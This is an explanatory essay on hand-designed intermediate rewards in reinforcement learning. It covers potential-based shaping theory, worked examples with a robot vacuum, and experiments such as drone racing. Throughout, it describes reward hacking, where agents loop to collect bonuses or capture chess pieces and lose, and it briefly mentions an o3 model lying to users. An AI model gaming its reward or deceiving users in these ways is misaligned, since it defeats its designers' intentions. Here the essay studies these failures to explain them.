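# Hand-designed intermediate rewards: do they make agents predictable at the cost of capability?

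## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Some designers reward the agent only for the final result, such as winning a game. Others also reward intermediate steps that they think lead to that result, such as capturing a piece. According to one argument in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, rewarding intermediate steps ties the agent to its designer's own way of doing the task, which makes its behaviour easier to predict but limits how good it can get.

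The usual example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which learned by playing against itself. It earned a reward for winning and a penalty for losing, but no reward before the game was over, so people are wrong when they sometimes call it "reward-free". Even the final reward depended on a rule that people had written. In Go, where players can disagree about who has won, the developers of AlphaGo and its successors used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which, as *The Reward Problem* (2024) notes, give a computable score for any game. The comparison is therefore between agents that earn only a final reward and agents that also earn hand-designed intermediate rewards.

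### The terms, in one household task

A robot vacuum cleaner that has to get back to its charging dock is an example of an agent. Its state at each moment includes its position, its battery charge and whatever its sensors register of the furniture. It chooses an action, such as a short move forward, back, left or right. The action leads to a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. Training changes the policy, which is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network. One run from the starting point to the dock is called an episode.

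What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, and not the next reward by itself. Designers usually discount later rewards, so that the return from time *t* onwards is

G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts; close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Suppose that docking pays 1, everything else pays 0, and γ is 0.99. A vacuum that docks on its tenth move has a return of 0.99⁹, or about 0.91. One that docks on its hundredth move has a return of about 0.37. Without discounting both would score exactly 1, and nothing in training would favour the quicker trip. The designer presumably wanted a quick trip, which shows how easily even a very simple reward can miss part of the true objective, the result that the designer actually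 wants.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward of 1 for docking and 0 otherwise is sparse, meaning that it comes rarely, in this case only on success. A dense reward comes at many or all steps. For example, the vacuum could receive a small penalty at every step, proportional to its distance from the dock.

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines three rewards for one task, in which a simulated two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. The "guiding" reward subtracts the distance between fingertip and target at every step and adds 1 when the fingertip is inside the target. The "contact" reward is 1 inside the target and 0 outside it. The "minimum-time" reward is −1 at every step until the fingertip arrives at the target nearly at rest, which ends the episode.

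Vasan and colleagues class the minimum-time reward as an extreme form of sparse reward, although it arrives at every step and so looks dense. Its value never changes, so no single step shows whether the arm is getting closer, and only the totals of whole episodes differ. How well a single reward separates a good move from a bad one therefore matters more than how often rewards arrive. Of the three rewards, only the guiding reward required the designers to decide in advance what progress looks like.

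Sparse rewards are hard to learn from for two reasons. The agent has to stumble on success before it can learn anything from it. If exactly one sequence of ten moves led to the dock, with four possible moves each time, a vacuum moving at random would find it about once in a million attempts. (Living rooms are more forgiving, because many paths lead to the dock.)

The other problem arises once the agent has succeeded. Suppose the vacuum docks after 200 moves. The move that mattered may have been the 140th, which took it out from behind the sofa, while most of the others were wandering. The reward arrives after move 200 and doesn't show which move deserved it. In 1961, Marvin Minsky named the problem of dividing credit for a success among the many decisions behind it the credit assignment problem. Learning algorithms solve it by comparing many episodes or by learning to estimate how promising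 each state is, but they need a lot of experience.

Agents rewarded only for the final outcome sometimes fail to learn the task. In 2016 Gautam Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to climb on columns of rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the altitude it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground, and it failed to learn in flights of realistic length. It learned best when they rewarded it every second according to the speed and acceleration of the air rising around it. This second reward included aeronautical knowledge that the agent had to discover for itself under the first.

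### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding hand-designed intermediate rewards to the true objective to guide learning. If R is the reward for the true objective and F is the designer's addition, the agent trains on R + F.

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a small wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came. So they began rewarding anything that faintly resembled one, at first just looking at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was bowling. According to Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the term first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article on how to teach animals. A magazine writer who doubted the article brought Skinner a Dalmatian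 and asked him to make it run up a wall. Skinner taped horizontal stripes to the wall to help him judge the height of each jump, rewarded higher and higher jumps, and had the dog running up the wall in twenty minutes. Peterson concludes from the photographs that the dog was probably jumping at the stripes, which Skinner had meant only for his own use.

As his animals improved, Skinner stopped rewarding the earlier approximations, so a pigeon that only looked at the ball soon got nothing for it. In what most machine-learning researchers now call shaping, by contrast, the added reward F often stays in place throughout training. An agent can then keep collecting it indefinitely, whether or not it ever finishes the task.

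### What to achieve, and how

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warn against hand-designed intermediate rewards in the second edition of the field's standard textbook (2018). They write that the reward is for communicating "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should earn reward for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game.

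For example, suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the designer adds 0.1 for each point of captured material on the usual scale (a pawn is 1 point, a queen 9). A program that captures 30 points of material and then loses scores 3 − 1 = 2. A program that wins quickly after capturing only a knight, worth 3 points, scores 1.3, so training on this reward favours the loss. The harm depends on the size of the bonus: if the designer adds only 0.01 per point, the same two games score −0.7 and 1.03, and training favours the win.

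Sutton and Barto recommend that designers put their knowledge somewhere other than the reward, for instance into the policy with which training starts or into the agent's first estimates of how good each state is, which later experience can correct. They also concede that an agent with limited time, computing power or information sometimes gets closer to its designer's goal by pursuing a different one. They give an example from evolution. Animals cannot sense the nutritional value of most foods, so they seek certain tastes, and this served them well for most of their history.

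The line between "what" and "how" is also not always sharp. In one of the textbook's own examples, a robot arm earns a reward of 1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small penalty for jerky motion. Whether smoothness is part of the job or a way of doing it depends on what the robot's owner cares about, and can't be determined from the mathematics.

The chess program that collects pieces and loses is an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's intention. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gives nearly the same definition in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, where he objects to applying the term more loosely to the lies that users had caught OpenAI's o3 model telling. Those users were talking to a finished model, which is normally no longer earning any reward. The model might have learned to cheat through reward hacking during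 training, but the lies alone do not establish that.

Agents can also hack shaped rewards. Suppose the vacuum gets 0.1 for every move that brings it nearer the dock and nothing for moving away. If it starts ten moves away, with γ still at 0.99, going straight to the dock yields a return of about 1.87. Rolling forward and back forever yields about 5.03, because every second move gets the 0.1, so the best policy under this reward never docks. The designer could remove the incentive to loop with potential-based shaping, which rewards only the discounted change in a score assigned to states and leaves the best policy unchanged.

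### The argument in four links

The claim about predictability and capability is a chain of four statements, and if any one of them is false, that weakens whatever depends on it.

1. Shaping carries the designer's knowledge into the agent.
2. This holds the agent to the designer's route, the way of doing the task that the designer had in mind when writing the intermediate rewards.
3. An agent that keeps to the designer's route is predictable.
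4. An agent that keeps to the designer's route has a ceiling, a limit on its true performance that lies below what the task itself allows.

All four hold in a favorable case. Suppose the vacuum can reach the dock in 30 moves through the hallway or 12 moves under the table. The designer has only thought of the hallway, and adds a single reward of 0.5 for passing its doorway, which the vacuum reaches on move 15. The hallway route now has a return of about 1.18, against 0.90 for the route under the table. The trained vacuum takes the hallway every time, as its designer expected, and every trip is 18 moves longer than necessary.

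In small variations of this example, shaping does not make the agent both more predictable and less capable. With a payment below about 0.17, the table route has the higher return again. The bonus may still have helped the vacuum early in training, before it had found the dock, but the designer's knowledge no longer constrains the route it ends up learning. If the designer wrote a reward that the vacuum can collect repeatedly by rolling back and forth, the vacuum responds to the shaping but leaves the designer's route in a way the designer did not foresee. And if the hallway happens to be the shortest route, keeping to it does not reduce capability.

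The ceiling is defined by comparing the shaped agent with the best performance the task allows, not with what an unshaped agent would actually reach. A vacuum with a sparse reward has no such ceiling but may still never find the dock. Shaping can therefore lower the limit on performance while raising the performance reached with a given amount of training. Anyone who claims that intermediate rewards reduce capability has to specify whether they are comparing the shaped agent with the best possible performance or with what an unshaped agent would reach.

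Roboticists already hold much of this view. Vasan and colleagues write that guiding rewards reflect the behaviour their designer prefers, and so can bias the agent towards inferior solutions. They treat this bias only as a drawback. In the alignment argument, it also helps the designer foresee what the agent will do.

### Predictability of route and of result

Predicting the result an agent will reach is different from predicting the route it will take. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* imagines a weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play an ordinary grandmaster. The watcher can predict with some confidence that Kasparov will win, but can predict almost nothing about his moves. He can only look for the best move using his own limited knowledge, which gives the same guess whichever player is to move.

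A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that an unpredictable route to a predictable result is nothing remarkable. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet anybody can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads, and a coin is not intelligent. The commenter is right that this pattern doesn't prove skill. But the coin forecast rests on averaging, while the forecast that Kasparov will win rests on knowing what he is trying to do and that he is good at it. If his opponent plays something unexpected, Kasparov's moves change and the forecast of a win mostly still holds.

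If training succeeds, an agent that learns from a sparse reward resembles Kasparov in this respect. Its designer can expect it to reach the dock but may have no idea how. The case for shaping as an aid to alignment needs the other kind of predictability, in which the designer can say beforehand that the vacuum will go by the hallway. Reward hacking can deprive the designer of both kinds. Anyone who adds up the rewards can easily predict that the vacuum will shuttle back and forth. The designer knows the reward too, but predicts wrongly by reasoning from the intended route instead of working out what maximises the reward.

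Even if all four links hold, a designer must still ask whether alignment is a reason to accept the ceiling on capability. This question is about values as much as learning, and a forum debate among alignment writers raised it in those terms. The answer depends partly on which kind of predictability the task requires. Predicting the result is enough in chess, where a strange move harms nobody, but it may not be enough in a house. A vacuum that knocks over a lamp on its way to the dock has still docked, so a reward for docking alone does not penalize the damage. The designer can include the lamp in the reward if she thinks of it beforehand. A known route offers some protection against the breakages she does not think of, and that may be worth a slower vacuum.

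## What the mathematics of shaping proves

How firmly an added reward keeps an agent on a known route depends on the form of the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to do this unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

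### The theorem

Potential-based shaping gives every state s a score, called its potential and written Φ(s). Designers usually choose it as a rough estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate used in the return. The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

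The first half of the result is that the shaped reward R + F has exactly the same optimal policies as R alone. This is true for any potential function Φ, even a badly mistaken one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this because scores from a vision language model will sometimes be wrong.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that the potential-based form is necessary if the best policy must be preserved without any assumption about how the environment behaves or what it rewards. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless too.) Roughly, an added reward without this form can give different totals to two routes between the same two states. In some environment, the route that receives less added reward is truly better, but by less than the difference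 in added reward, so the agent learns the wrong route. In many other environments, the same added reward does no harm. A designer who knows the task can therefore use more kinds of added reward safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

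### Why the added rewards cancel

The first half of the theorem follows from a short sum. Over three steps, with the usual discounting, the added rewards come to

(γΦ(s<sub>1</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)) + γ(γΦ(s<sub>2</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>1</sub>)) + γ²(γΦ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>2</sub>)) = γ³Φ(s<sub>3</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>)

Each score in the middle is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so it cancels. Over an episode of T steps, the sum telescopes to γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>).

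If the final state has a score of zero, the sum reduces to −Φ(s<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. An episode that never ends gives the same total if the scores are bounded, because γ<sup>T</sup> shrinks towards zero. The result also holds in random environments, because the sum is the same for every sequence of states that starts at s<sub>0</sub>, and therefore also on average.

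The original proof, set out in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, instead uses action values. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Shaping changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action is still the best. Shaping also subtracts Φ(s) from the action values of policies that are not optimal, so a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is nearly optimal after it.

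Final states must have a score of zero. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 10, γ is 0.9, and the designer gives the goal a score of −12 while a neighbouring state scores 0. The reward for the last step is then 10 + 0.9 × (−12) = −0.8, so the agent does better to stay away from the goal. Other states can have any score, and their scores can even change during training. If they do, according to Bahrpeyma, each step must subtract the old score of the state the agent leaves and add the updated score of the state it enters.

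### The bicycle that rode in circles

According to Ng and colleagues, some well-known failures of shaping came from added rewards that lacked the potential-based form. The classic case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) reports that the goal was 1000 metres from the start. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward while it approached the goal and losing nothing on the rest of each circle.

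In an example from Klassen's slides, each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1, and an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer instead assigns the positions scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewards the change in score, moving back loses an extra 3. The round trip then totals −2, as it did before shaping.

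Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, set up this failure deliberately. Their agent had to find the single opening in a wall or line of lava across a small grid. In one condition, it received a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank, with no penalty when the distance grew. None of the 20 training runs learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells earned about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, roughly as much as reaching the goal. When the same distances were used as potentials, most runs learned the task.

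### A shortcut and a designer's route

A bonus can also change the best policy without making the agent loop, as the hallway bonus did for the vacuum. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10, nothing else gives a reward, and γ is 0.9. A 3-step shortcut to the goal has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.10. The designer has thought only of a 6-step route, which has a return of 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90. She puts checkpoints at steps 2 and 4 of her route and gives the agent a bonus b the first time it passes each one.

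The two bonuses add 0.9b + 0.729b = 1.629b to the return of her route. With b = 1, her route is worth 7.53, still less than the shortcut's 8.10. Once b exceeds about 1.35, her route is worth more than the shortcut, so the best policy under the shaped reward follows her route. The agent then always takes the route she expected, but its true return is 27% lower than it would be with the shortcut.

Giving a milestone bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly in a loop, but the bonus can still change which course of action the agent prefers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, makes the same distinction.

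If the checkpoints instead give their bonus b on every visit, an agent that turns round and comes back can collect b on every second step. With b = 2, looping forever is worth 0.9 × 2 / (1 − 0.81) = 9.47, while completing the designer's route is worth 9.16. Even at the last checkpoint, where the goal is two steps away and worth 9, looping is worth 9.47, so the agent never arrives. Repeatable bonuses therefore do what the designer wants only in a narrow range, when b is between 1.35 and 1.9. The agent takes the shortcut if b is lower and loops if it is higher.

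Finally, suppose she uses potentials. She gives the five states along her route scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gives the start, the goal and the states on the shortcut a score of 0.

| Step on the designer's route | Score before | Score after | Added reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.567 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
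| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.328 |
| 6 (goal) | 5 | 0 | −5.0 | −2.952 |

The agent gets extra reward for each of the first five steps and loses all of it on the last. The extra reward adds up to zero, as it does on the shortcut, where every score is zero. If the start had a score of 1 instead, both totals would be 1 lower. In either case, the shortcut stays ahead by 2.20.

| Added reward | Shortcut | Designer's route | Looping forever | True return of the best policy |
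|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.10 | 5.90 | 0 | 8.10 |
| One-time bonuses, b = 1 | 8.10 | 7.53 | at most 1.63 | 8.10 |
| One-time bonuses, b = 2 | 8.10 | 9.16 | at most 3.26 | 5.90 |
| Repeatable bonuses, b = 2 | 8.10 | 9.16 | 9.47 | 0 |
| Potentials from 1 to 5 | 8.10 | 5.90 | 0 | 8.10 |

### No ceiling, no lasting hold

In the last row, the designer can be wrong about the route without hurting the agent's final performance. But the agent ends up on the shortcut, just as it would have without shaping, even if she wanted it to keep to her route. Shaping that provably doesn't limit final performance also can't keep the agent on a chosen route permanently. She can still predict what the agent will do if she works out the best policy herself, but that prediction comes from her knowledge of the task, not from the shaping.

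With other kinds of added reward, the size of the bonus that keeps the agent on the designer's route also sets how much true return she can lose. To keep the agent off a shortcut that is better by 2.20, she has to make her own route worth at least 2.20 more than it really is. In general, if the bonuses favour her route by an amount B over every alternative, the agent will stay on it against any alternative that is better by less than B, so she can lose up to B in true return. She loses nothing if her route was already the best or tied for best. A tiny bonus can break a tie between two equally good routes with no loss of true return, which potentials can never do.

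So the second and fourth links of the argument do go together, at least for an agent that has finished learning, because any hold that overrides a better route lowers performance. But lower performance doesn't imply that the agent follows the designer's route. The agent that loops between checkpoints has a true return of zero and comes nowhere near completing that route, so the designer has lost all the capability without gaining any of the predictability she wanted.

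### Potentials as a first guess

All of this concerns the best policy, which an agent reaches only with enough training, and sometimes not even then. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the theorem a "fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement", meaning that it identifies where learning would settle but not how quickly the agent gets there. A poor choice of Φ can slow learning without limit.

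Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what potentials do in the meantime. He considered Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of action values and corrects an entry after every step. The correction is proportional to an error: the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives potential-based rewards. The other receives no added rewards, but each of its action values starts out higher by Φ(s). For the first learner the error is

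r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's table already contains the same Φ terms, so its error is identical. Given the same experience, the two learners always make the same corrections. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values makes the same choices with both tables. Nearly all rules in use work this way.

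For these algorithms, then, potential-based shaping is a first guess about how promising each state is, which experience gradually overwrites. Sutton and Barto recommended almost exactly this when they told designers to put their knowledge into the agent's initial estimates rather than the reward.

A first guess can still matter for a long time. Suppose a Q-learner uses the potentials from the example and always chooses the action with the highest current value. At the start its two options look equal. If it tries the designer's route first, it reaches a state with a score of 1, and the value of that option rises to 0.9 (assuming that each correction replaces the old estimate completely). The option leading to the shortcut stays at 0. At every later state a step forward looks better than a step back, so the agent follows the scores to the goal, and with repetition its estimate for the route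 settles at the correct 5.90. The shortcut is still the best policy under the shaped reward, as the theorem requires, but this agent never tries it, however long it trains.

Real learners take some random actions to avoid this trap. Even so, the agent learns nothing in favour of the shortcut until it has followed it to the goal at least once. After that, its estimate for the shortcut rises towards 8.10 and the designer's influence ends. How long this takes depends on how often the agent explores and how long the shortcut is. The agent can easily complete a three-step shortcut by chance, but it might not complete a thirty-step one before training ends.

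Low starting values also cause problems. Wiewiora points out that if a learner's estimates all start below the true values, the time it takes to first reach a goal may grow exponentially with the size of the environment. If the estimates start too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because each lower-than-expected result leads the agent somewhere it hasn't been.

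### Same optimum, different learning

The equivalence is exact for algorithms that store their estimates in a table, but only approximate for those that use neural networks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a version for PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. Their version holds only under several conditions, including that the software does not rescale the rewards, but their own software did rescale them, as does much standard software. For a similar reason, *TACO* (2026), which uses potentials to train language models that call external tools, treats the theorem as an argument for the form of the reward and claims no guarantee for the complete training process.

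In the same grid experiments, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested not only the naive bonus but also two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and one on the length of the shortest open path. Neither potential changes the best policy, but on the grid with lava, agents learned faster with the path-based potential than with no shaping. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit there, since a straight line to the goal often leads into the lava.

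Both potentials made the agents die more often early in training. The potentials scored each state by its remaining distance to the goal, as a negative number, but lava had to score zero because it ends the episode. Halfway along the path, a step into lava therefore added about 0.5 to the reward, while the best step towards the goal added about 0.12. This advantage disappears over a whole episode, because shaping adds the same total whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, but agents early in training haven't yet learned this. In the first 500,000 training steps, with the wider of two fields of view, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, 29% with the path-based one and 23% without shaping.

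On the easier grid, which had a wall in place of the lava, 3 of 10 runs with the path-based potential and a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 unshaped runs learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was a small reward that negative scores produce even when the agent stands still. But when they shifted the scores so that standing still was penalized, 2 of 10 runs still failed, and they leave the cause open. With only ten runs per condition on small grids, the failure rates are rough. Still, some agents looped under a reward whose best policy is to reach the goal, which is clear evidence that preserving the best policy doesn't preserve the behaviour agents learn.

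Rewards outside the potential-based form also differ in how fast agents learn from them. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid and found about 5,000 under which a chosen target policy was optimal. The speed at which Q-learning adopted that policy varied greatly among the 5,000. In a second test, the agent had to walk along a chain of 60 states. It learned more slowly with equal rewards for subgoals every three states than with only a penalty per step and a reward at the goal. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. A designer's intermediate rewards can therefore slow learning even when they leave the best policy unchanged.

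### Searching less

When shaping speeds up learning, it is often because the agent searches less. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on the right. Without guidance, an agent that explores systematically has to cover nearly the whole maze. A rough estimate of each state's value lets it ignore the left half.

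They prove a version of this for an algorithm that explores by giving poorly known actions an extra bonus. Their variant uses the designer's value estimates to shrink the bonus where those estimates are low, and to cap the agent's own estimate for each state at β times the designer's, where β is at least 1. This can remove whole regions from the search. The main part of the reward lost during learning, which keeps growing with the length of training, depends only on the states that remain. In the long run the agent still does as well as it would have without help.

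That last guarantee assumes that no state is truly worth more than β times the designer's estimate. This assumption can easily fail in the shortcut example. The first state on the shortcut is worth 9, but if the designer has never thought about it and estimates 1, a β of 4 caps its value at 4. From the start, the shortcut then looks worth at most 3.6, less than the 5.90 of the designer's route, so the agent has no reason to go back to it. Gupta and colleagues describe a way to find a suitable β during training, which guards against this. Without such a safeguard, the mechanism that cuts off the left half of the maze can also cut off a better route.

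*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) describes a method in which the agent looks less far ahead and relies on a designer's estimate, h, of later rewards. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. The method lowers the discount rate from γ to λγ and adds (1 − λ)γh(s′) to the reward at each step, where s′ is the next state. At λ = 1 the agent faces the original task, and at λ = 0 it considers only the immediate reward and the estimate for the next state. Smaller values of λ make the problem easier to learn but bias the agent towards the designer's estimate.

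In the demonstration, the agent stands in a row of ten states. The best policy always moves right, although one early step in that direction carries a penalty and there is a small reward close by on the left. With λ = 0.5, the agent learns the best policy when its value estimate comes from a policy that moves at random, but not when it comes from a short-sighted policy. The random policy earns even less than the short-sighted one from the starting state, but its values rise towards the right, as the true values do. The estimate's usefulness therefore depends on whether it ranks the states in the right order, which it can do even when it is far off about how much they are worth.

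Cheng and colleagues start with strong guidance and raise λ as the agent gains experience. With the scores from the shortcut example as the estimate h, the designer's route wins at λ = 0.2, with 1.07 against 0.32 for the shortcut. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut is already ahead, with 2.03 against 1.57. The bias toward the designer's route is therefore strong early in training and later disappears. This is ideal for fast learning, because the bias is gone by the time it would do harm. A designer who wants a predictable route after training has to stop raising λ at some point and accept the bias permanently.

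### Limited agents and wrong rewards

So far the true reward has been the one to aim for, with any departure from it a cost. This changes if the agent can never become optimal, however long it trains, because it has too little time or memory to plan properly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, separate the designer's reward from the agent's. The designer wants a high return under her own reward, R<sub>O</sub>. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward R that, given to this particular agent in this particular environment, makes its behaviour score highest under R<sub>O</sub>:

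R* = argmax<sub>R</sub> E[ return under R<sub>O</sub> | the agent plans with R ]

For an agent with unlimited resources, R<sub>O</sub> itself is a solution, but a limited agent may do better with a different reward. Suppose an agent can look only two moves ahead in a large building with many side passages. If the only reward is at the exit, every move looks equally good until the exit is within two moves, so the agent wanders. Rewards at checkpoints two moves apart lead it out. Even if the checkpoints follow a detour, the designer gets a better result than with the true reward.

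Potentials can repair some of this damage. Sorg and colleagues show that adding them is equivalent to an old technique from game-playing programs, which stop looking ahead at a fixed depth and add a score for the position they have reached. If the agent's only defect is a short horizon, setting the scores to the true values of the states corrects it completely, and no other reward does better.

Many planners have further defects. Some sample only a few possible futures, and their errors build up along the whole line of moves they consider. A potential can't compensate for errors that occur partway, because the total reward it adds depends only on the first and last states. More general rewards can also depend on what happens in between, and Sorg and colleagues report that such rewards outperformed even the best position scores in their experiments with sampling planners. The guarantee of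 Ng and colleagues doesn't cover these rewards, so one that improves an imperfect agent's performance may lower a perfect agent's.

This weakens the case that an agent is worse off because its reward favours the designer's route. Whether it is worse off depends on what else it could have learned or worked out. But the benefit depends on the agent's limits. If the designer later gives the agent more computing power without changing the reward, the agent may become able to find the better route while the reward still ranks that route below the designer's.

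### Two sources of a ceiling

An agent can therefore get stuck on the designer's route for two different reasons. With one-time bonuses of 2, the designer's route earns more shaped reward than the shortcut, so more training makes the agent better at the wrong thing. The limit on its performance comes from the reward itself. With the potentials from 1 to 5, the shortcut still earns the most, but the agent explores less widely. More exploration can free it, because the limit depends on the particular learner and its training budget.

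The two agents behave the same way, taking six steps to the goal every time. One way to tell them apart is to start each on the shortcut and let it keep learning. If the optimum has moved, the agent will tend to drift back to the designer's route, where its reward is higher. It stays on the shortcut if the optimum is unchanged and the agent only searched too narrowly. Removing the bonuses is a less reliable test, because an agent that has stopped exploring may keep to the old route in either case, never learning that the shortcut is better.

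The difference also matters for predictability. If the bonuses change which route is optimal, an agent that gets better at learning will still follow that route, as long as the bonuses outweigh the gain from any better one. But if they only narrow the agent's search, each improvement in exploration makes it more likely to leave the route the designer expected, possibly without warning.

The theorem guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same only if the added rewards are potential-based, and Gupta and colleagues observe that designers rarely use such rewards. Most write bonuses by hand from what they know of the task and set their sizes by what seems to work. The theory allows these bonuses to change the optimal policy, narrow the agent's search, do both or do neither, and only an experiment can show which has happened.

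## Controlled comparisons of shaped and sparse rewards

To find out which of these effects an added reward has, researchers train the same agent with and without it and score both versions on the true objective. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of the reward, because researchers often make other changes at the same time, such as using a different rule for ending an episode, adding an opponent to train against or switching the learning algorithm.

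### Racing drones

In drone racing, small quadcopters fly laps through a series of gates. Most learning methods for the sport use a progress reward, which at each step equals the reduction in the drone's distance to the next gate. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) compared it with a sparser reward given only at gates and at the end of a lap. They trained four kinds of agent, using each reward both alone and against a competitor.

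With the sparser reward, a drone receives 10 for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It also receives small penalties for crashing and turning sharply. Drones trained with both the progress reward and an opponent also receive a reward for gaining ground on that opponent.

There were two tracks, a figure-eight with five gates and a more complex one with six, and each had a version with obstacles. The obstacles stood where a drone had to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it. Each drone that had trained alone made 50 attempts at three laps in simulation:

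| Track | Progress reward: success | Progress reward: lap time | Sparser reward: success | Sparser reward: lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | no laps | 98% | 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98% | 5.68 s | 94% | 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | no laps | 0% | 10.08 s (a few single laps) |

On the clear tracks, drones trained with the progress reward were faster by more than half a second a lap. The figure-eight track with obstacles comes closest to a controlled test of whether the shaped reward limits capability. Neither drone had a competitor and only the reward differed, but one succeeded 98% of the time and the other never completed a lap.

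Pasumarti and colleagues attribute the failure to the progress reward penalizing any move away from the next gate. The reward does penalize each step away, but not a whole detour that ends at the gate. Suppose the gate is 3 metres away and an obstacle blocks the last metre. A drone that flies straight at the obstacle earns 2 and gets stuck. A drone that first backs off to 4 metres, then flies round the obstacle and through the gate, earns −1 + 4 = 3 and can then earn more by approaching the following gate. Apart from discounting and the switch from one gate to the next, the progress reward is potential-based, with minus the distance to the gate as the potential, so in theory it should not make the detour a bad choice.

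The drones therefore probably failed because of how they explored during training. The detour begins with a loss of reward, and a drone that hasn't yet got round the obstacle has never experienced the gain that follows. On the complex track with obstacles, the drone with the progress reward hit nothing in 50 runs but never completed a lap, which would fit it stopping short of the obstacle. Pasumarti and colleagues did not test this explanation, for instance by starting drones partway round the detour. If it is right, the limit on performance comes from the learner and its training, and better exploration could remove it.

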